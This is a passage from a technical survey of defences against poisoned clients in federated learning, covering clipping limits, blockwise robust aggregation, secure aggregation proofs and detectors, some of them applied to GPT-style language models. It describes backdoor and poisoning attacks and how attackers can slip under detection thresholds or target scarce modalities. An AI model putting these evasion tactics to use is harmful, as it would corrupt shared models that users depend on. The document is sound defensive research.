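| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 3.0 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

As the limit rises, the first term of the bound grows at a rate of 2δ, while the second shrinks at a rate equal to the share of honest clients whose blocks exceed the limit. The bound is therefore lowest when that share is about 2δ. With a tenth of the clients poisoned, the server would clip the longest fifth of the honest blocks, and with a quarter poisoned it would clip half. This limit minimises an upper bound, and the actual deviation may be lowest at a different limit. Computing it also requires δ and the lengths of the honest blocks, which the server does not know.

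The bias mostly affects clients with unusual data. At a limit of 1.0, the client whose motion update has length 3.0 loses two thirds of that update, while five of the others lose nothing.

### Choosing a limit in practice

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested limits on whole updates as a defense against backdoor attacks. The experiments used handwritten digits divided among 3,383 clients, with 30 taking part in each round, and CIFAR-10 divided among 100 clients, with 40 taking part in each round. In one attack on the digits, a malicious client tried to make the model classify every 7 as a 1. Without a limit, one client could plant this backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30.

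A limit of 1.0 for the digits and 5.0 for CIFAR-10 stopped the attack with hardly any loss of accuracy, even when the attacker took part in every round. Limits of 10 for the digits and 30 for CIFAR-10 were too loose to stop it. Limits of 0.1 for the digits and 1.0 for CIFAR-10 slowed training, because honest clients had to shorten their updates too much. The right limit depends on the model, the training settings and the data, so a server cannot copy it from another federation.

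Honest updates tend to shrink as the model converges, so a fixed limit gives an attacker more influence late in training. Lycklama and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 1.5 times the median length of the clients' current updates. The median resists false lengths as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. This rule stopped the attack without slowing training. Its limits ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for CIFAR-10.

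For a multimodal model, the server could compute a separate median for each block, using only the clients that recorded that modality. This extends single-modality work, and the factor of 1.5 may need adjusting for each encoder. With streaming data, honest updates could grow again when conditions change, and a moving limit would allow for that.

### What clipping does not stop

Clipping mainly reduces the advantage of model poisoning over data poisoning. When Lycklama and colleagues enforced their median-based limit, data poisoning reached at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of the best model-poisoning attack. A client that trains normally on bad data may never exceed the limit, so clipping helps against bad data mainly when false readings make a gradient unusually long.

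The defense also becomes weaker as the number of malicious clients grows. For the digits, the backdoor almost never worked when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were malicious, but it worked more than half the time at 26.7%. This trend agrees with the theory, in which the bound 2δτ_m grows with δ, although the bound applies to the size of the deviation rather than the success of a backdoor.

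Rare inputs are harder to protect. Lycklama and colleagues repeated the digit attack with 7s written in the European style, which few honest clients had. Despite the limit, a single attacker who took part in every round reached 50% backdoor accuracy after 75 rounds, while the attack on ordinary 7s stayed below 10%. Few honest updates correct a mistake on rare inputs, so the attacker's small changes accumulate. The same could happen with an unusual movement in accelerometer data, though these experiments used only images.

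For attacks that lower accuracy on all inputs, the evidence is more favourable. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that limiting the length of updates is enough to protect federations of phones in practice, but this also rests on models with a single kind of input and very small shares of malicious clients.

### Robust aggregation by block

The server can also run a robust rule on each block and join the results. This also helps when different clients corrupt different blocks. Suppose five clients record images, motion and sound. The first has a bad camera, the second a bad motion sensor and the third a bad microphone. Three of the five updates contain a directly corrupted encoder block, so a rule that sorts whole clients into good and bad would have to count most of them as bad. But for each encoder, only one client has false readings in that modality.

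*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) gives the theory for this kind of corruption. In each coordinate, an attacker can change the values of up to q of the n clients, and the set of clients can differ between coordinates. For example, the attacker might alter random pieces of data in transit. A rule has dimensional Byzantine resilience if, on average, its result still points roughly in the direction of the true gradient and does not become too large.

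Neither the plain average nor any rule that returns one of the updates it received has this property. If every client's update has one corrupted coordinate, Krum has no clean update to choose. The coordinate-wise median has the property when fewer than half of the values in each coordinate are corrupt and the honest gradients do not vary too much. Xie and colleagues assume that honest gradients come from the same distribution, so their theorem does not cover clients with different kinds of data. *Phocas* (2018) restates the property as a limit on the expected squared distance from the true gradient, which is closer to a limit on ε_m.

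Running Krum on each block protects against a case between these two models, where the set of bad clients may differ between blocks but each client is either good or bad within a block. This protects the encoders better than the head. In the example, all three bad sensors affect the head, so most of its updates are corrupted. If the head has a single layer, the server can group its weights by modality. The three sensors' direct effects then fall into separate groups, but their indirect effects still reach every group.

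García-Márquez and colleagues proved that a rule with the ordinary form of resilience remains resilient when the server applies it layer by layer, provided that it is resilient in every layer. They also argue that the guarantee can improve, because the bound on the angle between Krum's output and the true gradient grows with the number of parameters, and each layer has fewer. But each layer also has only part of the gradient, and the bound depends on the ratio of noise to gradient. Suppose two layers have noise of 3 and 1 and gradients of length 10 and 2. Their ratios are 0.30 and 0.50, while the ratio for the whole model is √10 / √104 = 0.31. The worst layer's ratio can never be smaller than the whole model's, so the worst-layer angle cannot establish an improvement. The advantage of separate blocks is that they limit each ε_m, which matters because the Euclidean regret penalty counts each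 block's deviation separately.

### Experiments with layers

García-Márquez and colleagues compared Krum with two other rules on image data. The medoid rule returns the update closest to all the others, and a version of Bulyan averages the five updates with the best Krum scores. Most tests had 200 clients, but the test with one celebrity per client had 1,800. Malicious clients gave random labels to some of their images. The table gives average accuracy under attack, in per cent.

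| Data | Krum | Krum by layer | Medoid | Medoid by layer | Bulyan | Bulyan by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.6 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.9 | 86.5 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Digits, one writer per client | 90.3 | 92.7 | 89.7 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| Faces, one celebrity per client | 72.3 | 84.1 | 87.6 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 75.7 |

Applying the rules layer by layer usually raised the accuracy of Krum and the medoid by two or three points and made almost no difference to Bulyan. On the face data, where clients differed a great deal, it raised Krum's accuracy by 12 points but lowered that of the other two rules by about 7. When the server also compared updates by direction and clipped them to their median length, all three rules reached between 88% and 90% accuracy there.

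These results are weak evidence about poisoning, because the attack hardly lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary Krum reached 84.4% without the attack and 83.6% with it. The combined method raised Krum's accuracy on the faces by about 16 points whether or not there were malicious clients, so much of the benefit may come from repairing the damage that Krum does to honest training. Layer-by-layer Krum did better on the faces with the attack (84.1%) than without it (71.2%), which suggests large random differences between runs.

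*LEGATO* (2021), an earlier method, weights gradients according to each layer's robustness. Layers process the same input one after another, whereas the encoders for different modalities process different inputs in parallel. A gain from separating layers therefore does not show that separating modalities would give the same gain.

### A multimodal experiment

*Communication-Efficient and Robust Multi-Modal Federated Learning via Latent-Space Consensus* (Badi, Ben Issaid and Bennis, 2026) tested robust averaging with several modalities and malicious clients. It used recordings of human activities from 14 wearable devices and treated each device as a client. Three clients had only an accelerometer, three had only a gyroscope and eight had both.

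The clients in this system keep their own models and never average their parameters. Each client computes the average features of every activity, converts them into a short list of numbers in a common format, and shares this list. Training then pulls every client's features for an activity towards a common target. Badi and colleagues used either the mean or the geometric median of the clients' lists as the target. As the number of malicious clients rose, accuracy stayed higher with the geometric median than with the mean.

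The experiment suggests that robust averaging can help when clients have different sensors. It does not test separate limits for each modality, because the lists from accelerometers and gyroscopes go into the same median. The masking example and the advantage of separate clipping follow from arithmetic, but we can only infer from work on images and text how much separate clipping would improve a trained multimodal model.

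### False alarms and parts that do not fit

Some defences test each block and reject those that look unusual. If each test wrongly flags 5% of honest clients, three independent tests flag

1 − 0.95³ = 14%

of them at least once. Among 50 honest clients, about seven would fail a test, compared with two or three under a single test. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each test would have to flag only 1.7% of honest clients, and this stricter standard would let more poisoned blocks pass. The three tests are not independent in practice, because an unusual prediction error affects every block. The overall rate then usually lies between 5% and 14%.

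If a server rejects only the flagged block and keeps the rest of the client's update, it loses about 5% of the honest contributions to each block instead of 14% of all honest updates. But the encoder and the head may then come from different sets of clients and may work poorly together.

Suppose a client's prediction depends on the product of an encoder weight and a head weight, as in the earlier four-parameter model. Client A returns an encoder weight of 2 and a head weight of 0.5, and client B returns 0.5 and 2. The product is 1 for both, so they make the same predictions. If Krum selects the encoder from A and the head from B, the product is 4. Averaging both blocks over both clients gives 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56, which is also wrong but much closer to 1.

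The problem is smaller when every client takes one short step from the same shared model, because the weights differ little, and it grows with the number of local steps. Rules that return a single client's block are more exposed to it than rules that average many clients. A mismatch could explain why layer-by-layer selection hurt the medoid on the faces, but García-Márquez and colleagues did not test this. The explanation fits less well with Bulyan, which averages five clients but was hurt by a similar amount.

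### When a minority becomes a majority

Clients in a multimodal federation often lack some sensors. *Boosting Multimodal Federated Learning via Chained Modality Optimization* (2026) considers clients that each hold a different subset of the modalities, with some clients holding only one. A common solution is to average each encoder only over the clients that have its modality. *Role-Aware Multi-modal federated learning system for detecting phishing webpages* (2025) describes FedMM, which does this and leaves the final classifier on each client.

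A small share of malicious clients overall can be a majority of the clients that have a given modality. Suppose 10 of 50 clients (20%) are malicious, but only 15 clients record audio. If all 10 malicious clients record audio, they make up two thirds of the clients that train the audio encoder. No robust aggregation rule can then guarantee a finite bound on their influence over the encoder, and a median would follow the malicious updates.

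Malicious clients would rarely form such a majority if they were a random tenth of a much larger population. If they were a random 10 of these 50, they would make up at least eight of the 15 audio clients in about one case in 2,600. But an attacker who knows which modality is scarce can target the clients that record it. A malicious client may also claim to have a microphone and submit invented recordings.

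Including the 35 clients without audio in the median does not solve the problem. In the system of Wang and colleagues, a client with a missing sensor sends a gradient of zero for that sensor's encoder. With 35 of the 50 gradients at zero, the median would be zero in every coordinate, and the audio encoder would never learn, even without an attack.

Clipping still limits the size of the damage. If the server divides the sum of the clipped audio blocks by 50, the ten malicious clients can contribute a vector of length at most 0.2τ. But the five honest clients contribute at most 0.1τ, so the malicious ones can still reverse the direction of the update.

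A server could stop training an encoder when too few clients provide its modality. For example, if up to 10 clients may be malicious, the server would need at least 21 clients with audio to guarantee an honest majority. With only 15, it could keep the last trusted version of the audio encoder, but the model would then stop adapting to new sounds.

### Limits under secure aggregation

A server that inspects individual updates may learn something about the clients' data. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates. Each client adds a random mask to its update, and the masks cancel in the sum. For example, three clients with values of 2, 3 and −1 add masks of 7, −4 and −3, so they send 9, −1 and −4. The server adds these to get 4, the sum of the true values, but it cannot recover any individual value.

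The server therefore cannot sort the clients' values or measure the distances between them, which the median and Krum require. But clipping applies to one client at a time, so a client can shorten its own update and prove that it did so, and the server still needs only the sum. Since every hidden update is within the limit, the bound of 2δτ still holds.

The proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. In Lycklama and colleagues' system, each client first sends a commitment, which hides the update but prevents the client from changing it later. The client then proves that the committed update is within a limit on its total length or on its largest coordinate. The server checks the proof, and a failure means that the client has broken the rule.

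To set a limit from the median length, the server also has to learn the length of each update. Lycklama and colleagues consider this a minor loss of privacy. Clients don't have to prove the lengths they report, because the median is robust to a minority of false reports.

At first, these proofs required clients to send a lot of data. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) compares how much each client sends when there are 1,000 clients and each update has about 262,000 entries. Sending an update openly takes 705 kilobytes per client, while the commitments and proofs in RoFL take more than 51 megabytes. ACORN-detect reduces this to about one megabyte, almost the same as secure aggregation without checks. A client on an ordinary laptop needs less than 80 seconds to process an update with 250,000 entries.

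ACORN-detect has to abandon the round when a client cheats, so a single attacker could keep interrupting training. A second version, ACORN-robust, removes the cheating client and finishes the sum. It needs 1.35 megabytes per client if up to 5% of clients are malicious, but 14 megabytes if a third are. Its removal procedure also takes many rounds of messages, which is slow when clients are phones with unreliable connections.

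*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) needs three message rounds for any number of clients, compared with 9 to 13 for ACORN-robust with 1,000 clients, but each client does about 1.6 times as much computation. Both protocols keep updates private only if the server follows the rules. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) ties the proofs directly to the encrypted updates, so it needs no separate commitments.

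In these systems, each client proves that its whole update meets one limit. A limit for an encoder is the same kind of condition on part of the update, so clients could in principle prove that they meet M + 1 separate limits. This is an inference, and the overhead would depend on the protocol. Setting the limits from medians would also require each client to reveal M + 1 lengths instead of one, which would show which modalities it recorded.

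Robust rules are much harder to combine with hidden updates. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) points out that neither RoFL nor ACORN supports them. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof must not reveal which of two values is larger, so even a simple comparison takes many steps. The median and Krum need very many comparisons. Some systems run versions of Krum on hidden updates, but this takes a lot of computing resources.

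Lesaignoux and colleagues replaced these rules with a simpler one that rejects updates whose direction differs too much from the sum of all updates. Their server can prove to outsiders that it applied the rule correctly, which protects against a dishonest server changing the result. However, the server sees every update, so the method does not provide secure aggregation.

A valid proof shows only that an update is short enough. A client with poisoned data can produce one by training normally and clipping the result. If most of the audio clients are malicious, secure aggregation makes the poisoning harder to discover, because the server cannot see that the audio blocks disagree.

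## Detecting poisoned clients

Clipping limits how far a poisoned client can move the model in one round, but the client stays in the average and can push in the same direction every round. A server that identifies poisoned clients can remove their updates, which lowers both the client deviation ρ_m and the aggregate deviation ε_m in later rounds. If it removes honest clients by mistake, it loses their data and introduces a new deviation.

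### Scores and thresholds

In most detectors, the server computes a feature of each client's update, such as its direction or its values in one layer, and scores how unusual that feature is. It then drops updates that score above a threshold or gives them less weight. In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020), for example, the server compresses each update into a short list of features and sets the threshold only after all updates have arrived, so attackers cannot know it in advance.

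A common threshold is the mean of the scores plus λ times their standard deviation. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) uses this rule with λ = 2. However, the high scores of poisoned clients raise the mean and the standard deviation, and therefore the threshold, so a group of poisoned clients can escape detection. In the table, there are 50 clients, and each honest client scores 0.1 and each poisoned client scores 1.0.

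| Poisoned clients | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Poisoned clients caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 1.19 | 0 |

The result would be the same if the poisoned clients had scores of 100. Hallaji and colleagues justify their rule with Cantelli's inequality, which also implies that the share of scores above the threshold is less than 1/(1 + λ²). With λ = 2, the server can exclude at most nine of 50 clients in a round. Their tests included up to ten malicious clients among 50, and with ten, at least one must escape exclusion in every round.

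When poisoned clients are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned clients and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Among 50 clients, five of them poisoned, it flags an average of 4.5 poisoned clients and about two honest ones. Among 10,000 phones, ten of them poisoned, it flags an average of nine poisoned phones and about 500 honest ones. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) argues that defences that intervene in every round lower accuracy even without an attack, and that a server should activate them only when an attack may have happened.

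### Directions of greatest variation

Tolpegin and colleagues look for poisoned clients by examining the part of each update that label flipping changes most. For a suspected source class, such as dogs, the server subtracts the shared model's parameters from each client's and keeps only the head weights that feed that class. It collects these differences over many rounds and rescales each weight's differences to mean 0 and variance 1. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and plots the differences along the two strongest directions. If the server does not know the source class, it repeats the analysis for every class.

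This method needs only the clients' updates. In the tests, 2 to 20% of the 50 clients flipped labels, and their updates formed clusters visibly separate from those of the honest clients. The clusters stayed separate even though each plot combined about 190 rounds, during which the model changed. But a person has to read the plots. Tolpegin and colleagues set no threshold and give no detection or false-alarm rates.

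Their random division of the data also makes the task easier. Suppose honest updates have a variance of 1 in every direction, and poisoning shifts 10% of the clients by 5 in one direction. The variance in that direction becomes

1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 3.25

so PCA ranks it first. If only 2% of the clients are poisoned, the variance is 1.49. With uneven data, the honest clients' different mixtures of classes might produce a variance of 4 in two other directions. The two strongest directions would then show which classes each client has, and the poisoning would not appear in the plot.

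### Similar clients

Krum favours updates that lie close together, whereas FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh published in 2020, gives such updates less weight. It relies on the idea that attackers with the same goal send similar updates, while honest clients with different data do not. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far to get a total S_k, and compares the directions of these totals. Leaving out some later adjustments, the weight of client k is

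1 − (largest value of cos(S_k, S_j) over all other clients j)

The cosine is 1 when two totals point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, three honest clients might each have a largest cosine of 0.3 with any other client, while two attackers have a cosine of 0.95 with each other. Each honest client then gets a weight of 0.7 and each attacker gets 0.05, which reduces the attackers' share of the average from 40% to under 5%.

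FoolsGold requires the server to store every client's total but needs no data. It can also work when most clients are malicious, because it does not rely on a majority. However, a single attacker keeps its weight because no other client sends similar updates. Honest clients with similar data can lose their weight, and Hallaji and colleagues note that FoolsGold tends to flag honest clients by mistake. Several attackers could also avoid detection if their updates varied enough, and updates from diffusion-generated samples appeared to vary this much in two dimensions.

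### Trusted data and trusted clients

FLTrust, a method from 2021, compares each update with one that the server computes itself on a small set of trusted data. If G_0 is the server's update, client k gets the weight

max(0, cos(G_k, G_0))

The server also rescales every client's update to the length of G_0 before averaging, so no client gains influence by sending a longer one. An update that points away from G_0 gets no weight. An honest client's update also gets no weight if the client's data are so unusual that the update is at a right angle to the server's.

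The trusted data must therefore resemble the honest clients' data. Hallaji and colleagues object that using a fixed test set on the server assumes the data do not change over time, which is a particular problem for streaming sensors. A multimodal model would also need trusted samples of every modality. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes SafeFL, a method intended to avoid collecting real data. The server builds a synthetic dataset from the shared model's changes over time and uses it to tell malicious clients from honest ones.

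*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the server knows at least two honest clients. The server uses PCA to reduce each update to two numbers, then applies density-based clustering, which joins points that have enough neighbours within a set radius. It takes this radius from the distances between the known honest clients. With four such clients there are six distances, and the default setting uses the second smallest.

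The server normally accepts the cluster that contains the two clients whose distance set the radius. It drops any member that lies more than three radii from every known honest client, because attackers could otherwise form a chain of updates leading away from the cluster. The server then clusters a second time, adding artificial points near the cluster's edge to reconnect honest clients with unusual data. It does not include these points in the average.

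Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the LIE and Min-Max attacks, malicious clients send fabricated updates that stay close to honest ones. FLGuardian clusters the clients separately for each layer of the model.

| Method | No attack | LIE, 10% malicious | Min-Max, 10% | LIE, 60% | Min-Max, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
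| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 53.4 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| FLGuardian | 81.4 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 |

With 60% malicious clients, only EnCAgg stayed accurate under these two attacks, although FLTrust reached 79.4% under a third. EnCAgg could do this because it had clients known to be honest, and a cluster's size alone does not show whether its clients are honest. The result is therefore little evidence of how it would perform in federations where the server does not know that any client is honest. The malicious clients in these tests fabricated their updates and did not change their data, so the results do not directly apply to data poisoning.

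### Consistency over time

FLDetector, from 2022, uses each client's past behaviour. The server predicts a client's next update from its previous one,

predicted G_k,t = G_k,t−1 + H · (Θ_t − Θ_t−1)

where H is an estimate of how the gradient changes when the parameters move. A client's score is the average distance between its predicted and actual updates over several rounds. The server stores past updates but needs no data. Li and colleagues point out that the method depends on clients having regular histories.

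FLDetector was designed to detect fabricated updates. But a client that trains correctly on the same poisoned data every round can be just as predictable as an honest one. In the earlier sensor example, the gradient is the model θ minus the client's average reading, so H is 1. An honest client has an average reading of 0 and a poisoned one has 5. When θ moves from 1.0 to 0.8, the honest gradient goes from 1.0 to 0.8 and the poisoned one from −4.0 to −4.2. The server predicts both exactly, so both clients have a score of 0.

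With streaming data, an honest client could look more suspicious than a poisoned one. If a person switches from walking to climbing stairs, the phone's updates may change abruptly, while a constant false offset in another phone's sensor causes no jump after the round in which it begins.

Sun and colleagues argue that detectors which look for statistical outliers fail when poisoned samples closely resemble real ones. Their defence also examines each client's models over time, but it uses the consistency of generated samples as a sign of poisoning. This suits VagueGAN, whose samples have little variety, but may work less well against generators with more varied samples.

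### Activations and normalisation layers

FedNIA compares how the clients' models respond to the same inputs. In every round, the server generates 100 inputs of random noise, feeds them into each client's model and averages each neuron's output over those inputs. It does the same with the shared model and trains an autoencoder on the resulting averages. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, usually poorly if the input is unlike its training data. Each client's score is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing that client's averages.

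The server needs no real data, but it must have access to each client's full model, and most clients must be honest. The autoencoder's training gives each layer equal weight so that large layers do not dominate. But the final score adds up the squared errors of all neurons, so errors in large layers can still mask those in a small layer.

Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA on three image datasets divided unevenly among 50 clients, of which 2 to 20% were malicious. The attacks were corrupted images, flipped labels and backdoors. FedNIA ranked first for every dataset and attack, but its lead over RFA, a method that uses the geometric median, was not statistically significant for backdoors, nor was its lead over the clustering method FLAME for flipped labels. Hallaji and colleagues give false-alarm and miss rates only in a chart. Lowering λ from 2 to 1 caused many more false alarms, and raising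 it to 3 caused many more misses.

FedLNS, the method of Li and colleagues for language models, examines only the normalisation layers. For each parameter in these layers, the server takes the change s that a client made and computes

z = (s − median) / MAD

The median covers the latest stored changes from all clients seen so far. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance from that median. If five clients have changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0, the median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1, so the last client has a z of 30. With the mean and standard deviation, the same client would be only 1.99 standard deviations above the mean and fall below a threshold of 2.

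The server then checks whether the clients in the current round form one group or two. It fits a one-group and a two-group statistical model and chooses between them with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. If it chooses the one-group model, it keeps every client. Otherwise, it keeps the group whose z values are typically smaller. This method doesn't require choosing a threshold or knowing how many clients are malicious.

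FedLNS cannot detect poisoned clients until enough clients have taken part. In the tests, 20 of 200 clients took part in each round, and the server left the model unchanged until 100 different clients had participated, which takes about seven rounds. Compared with starting immediately, waiting for 150 clients lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error for text, by 11 to 75% over the first ten rounds of actual training. As the share of malicious clients rose from 0 to 40%, the perplexity of a GPT-style model rose by 28% with plain averaging but by only 3% with FedLNS.

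These figures measure the trained model's performance, not how many malicious clients the server caught. A model can perform well even if the server wrongly excludes many honest clients, as long as their data is ordinary. When Li and colleagues forced the server to split the clients into two groups every round, the results hardly changed.

None of these experiments used a multimodal model, but Wang, Zhong and colleagues proposed a detector for such models, which they combine with a way of limiting the damage. FedLNS could be difficult to apply to a multimodal model because it summarises each client by the median size of its z values. If the poisoned encoder holds fewer than half of the normalisation parameters, this median may barely rise, and the server might keep the wrong group. Computing a separate median for each encoder would avoid this.

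### What detection errors cost

Li and colleagues derive a bound that separates the effects of misses and false alarms. Let μ be the weight that malicious clients still have in the average after screening. Let χ be the distance between the average gradient of the remaining honest clients and that of all honest clients. If gradients have a length of at most G, the expected error of the server's update is at most

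(1 − μ)χ + 2Gμ + (drift from local steps)

Missed poisoned clients increase μ, and false alarms increase χ. If false alarms affect honest clients at random, χ may stay small. χ grows when false alarms mostly affect clients with rare data, because other clients can't replace what those clients contribute.

As an example, ten clients train one parameter that can range from −1 to 1. Seven honest clients have a gradient of 0.95, and an eighth honest client, which has rare data, has a gradient of 1.35, so the honest average is 1.0. The other two clients are poisoned and have a gradient of −4.0. The table shows the aggregate deviation and the Euclidean regret penalty, which is the deviation times the diameter of the parameter's range, 2.

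| Clients the server removes | Average update | Aggregate deviation | Penalty per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| One poisoned client | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Both poisoned clients | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Both poisoned clients and the one with rare data | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In a single round, missing a poisoned client does far more harm than flagging an honest one, but the harm from permanently flagging an honest client accumulates over rounds. The next table assumes that these gradients stay the same for 10,000 rounds.

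| Outcome | Total penalty | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Server never catches the attackers | 20,000 | 2.00 |
| Server removes both after 50 rounds | 100 | 0.01 |
| Server removes both and the client with rare data after 50 rounds | 1,095 | 0.11 |
| Server removes both after 500 rounds | 1,000 | 0.10 |

If the rest of the regret bound is 10√T, or 1,000 here, the total bound is 21,000 when the attackers stay and 1,100 when the server removes them after 50 rounds. The penalty for the first 50 rounds stays at 100 however long the run continues, so its average per round tends to zero. Permanently excluding the client with rare data adds a penalty of 0.10 in every later round, so its average tends to 0.10. In this example, waiting 500 rounds is slightly better than excluding that client by mistake after 50.

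These totals come from the round-by-round calculation for a convex loss and one local step, because Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues would not reflect the benefit of early removal.

A server that permanently excludes clients after one alarm can soon lose almost all its honest ones. If each round has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest client has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 rounds without one. Suppose the server instead divides the run into periods of 50 rounds and excludes a client only if it flags that client at least five times in one period. An honest client then has about a 3% chance of exclusion over 10,000 rounds, while the server will almost certainly exclude a poisoned client within the first 50 rounds if it flags that client half the time.

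### Rare data, small shifts and malicious majorities

The calculation fails for honest clients with unusual data, because their data cause false alarms repeatedly. If the server flags such a client in 20% of rounds, the five-alarm rule has a 98% chance of excluding it within the first 50 rounds. Repeated testing removes random errors but not those caused by lasting differences between clients. The same problem could arise with sensor data if, for example, a person with an unusual gait always produced unusual accelerometer updates.

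Attackers can also keep their shifts small enough to stay within the threshold. Suppose the server in the ten-client example removes any client whose gradient is more than 0.5 from the honest average, and the poisoned clients send 0.5 instead of −4.0. The server keeps them, the average update is 0.9, and the penalty is 0.2 per round. Over 10,000 rounds the total penalty is 2,000, which is 20 times the total from the larger attack that the server stops after 50 rounds.

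A stricter threshold does not necessarily help. With a threshold of 0.3, the poisoned clients would have to send at least 0.7, but the server would also remove the honest client with a gradient of 1.35. The average update would then be about 0.89, and the penalty would be 0.21 per round, slightly more than before.

Averaging a client's updates over many rounds makes small shifts easier to detect. If updates vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, their average over 225 rounds has a standard deviation of 1/15, so a shift of 0.2 is three standard deviations from zero. But the honest client with rare data also has a lasting shift, 0.35 in the example, and averaging makes it even clearer. To tell this client from a poisoned one, the server would need other evidence, such as trusted data that include the rare case.

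Clustering without a trusted reference fails when most clients are malicious, because the largest cluster is then the malicious one. To avoid this, *FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the server treat each client's model as a vector and drop any that is a linear combination of the others, on the grounds that it adds no new information. The paper reports that targeted attacks rarely succeeded when 20 to 80% of clients were malicious, although the model stayed accurate only when no more than 50% were.

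The principle does not explain these results well. Each of the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) is a combination of the other two, so which one the server drops depends on their order, not on which is malicious. Large models trained on different data are also almost never exact combinations of one another, so in theory the server would keep nearly all of them.

Trusted data or known honest clients offer a clearer way to deal with a malicious majority, but a multimodal server needs them for each modality. In the earlier example, 10 of the 15 clients with audio were malicious. To protect the audio encoder with EnCAgg, the server would have to know at least two of the five honest clients and see their individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

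## Correcting poisoned features and repairing the model

When a server removes a client, it loses the client's good data along with the bad. A phone with a false gyroscope signal may still have correct accelerometer readings and correct labels. If the client could correct the features from the false readings, the rest of its data could stay in training. Correction does not help once poisoned updates have changed the shared model, so the server then has to rebuild the model after it finds the attackers.

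### Pulling features towards a class average

Wang and colleagues designed a correction method to go with their regret bound. The method uses prototypes, each of which is the average feature vector of one class in one modality, such as the average gyroscope features of people walking.

In every round, each client computes its own prototype v_k for each class and modality by averaging the features of its samples. It leaves out any modality with a quality mark q of 0, which means that the sensor is delivering poor data. Normal data have a mark of 1. The server then averages the prototypes over the K clients and over all rounds so far:

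v_t = (1/K) Σ_k v_k,t

v̄_t = ((t − 1) · v̄_{t−1} + v_t) / t

If a coordinate averaged 1.0 over the first nine rounds and is 0.5 in the tenth, its new average is 0.95. Wang and colleagues average over rounds because the data from a single round may be unrepresentative or lack some classes.

The server sends the averages back to the clients. A client with q = 0 for some modality adds a term to its loss. If z is the feature vector of a sample in that modality, y its label and d the Euclidean distance, the extra term is

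P = −log [ exp(−d(z, v̄_y)) / Σ_c exp(−d(z, v̄_c)) ]

and the client minimises

cross-entropy + β(1 − q)P

where β sets the strength of the correction. P is small when the features are much closer to the prototype of their own class than to the others.

Suppose the gyroscope prototypes are (1, 0) for walking and (0, 1) for standing. Noise has moved the features of a walking sample to (0.4, 0.6), which is 0.85 from the walking prototype and 0.57 from the standing one, so P is 0.84. If training moves the features to (0.9, 0.1), P falls to 0.28.

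The correction works through the encoder's parameters, so it takes time. In the first round with bad data, the client still computes the same corrupted gradient and adds the gradient of P to it. The client deviation ρ_m need not fall in that round and may even rise. It can fall later if the encoder learns to give noisy readings nearly the same features as clean ones, but Wang and colleagues do not prove that this happens.

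### Tests with noisy sensors

Wang and colleagues tested the correction on UCI-HAR and MVSA-Single, with five clients and ten runs per setting. They used the sensor noise described earlier, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. With β = 0.5, the correction recovered part of the accuracy lost to noise on both datasets, and its advantage grew as training went on. Accuracy still fell when noise affected more rounds, because the prototypes then received fewer clean updates.

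Sending prototypes adds little communication. UCI-HAR has two modalities and six activities, and each encoder outputs 128 features, so a client sends 1,536 extra numbers per round, or about 6 kilobytes at the usual 32 bits per number. Wang and colleagues also tried 2 and 4 bits, and accuracy dropped only slightly.

These tests had no attacker. The noise was random, the labels were correct, and the researchers knew which data they had made noisy.

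### What an attacker could do to the correction

The quality mark comes from monitoring the client's sensor. If an attacker flips labels or changes readings after the sensor records them, the sensor still works normally. The mark stays at 1, so the client applies no correction and its poisoned samples enter the prototypes.

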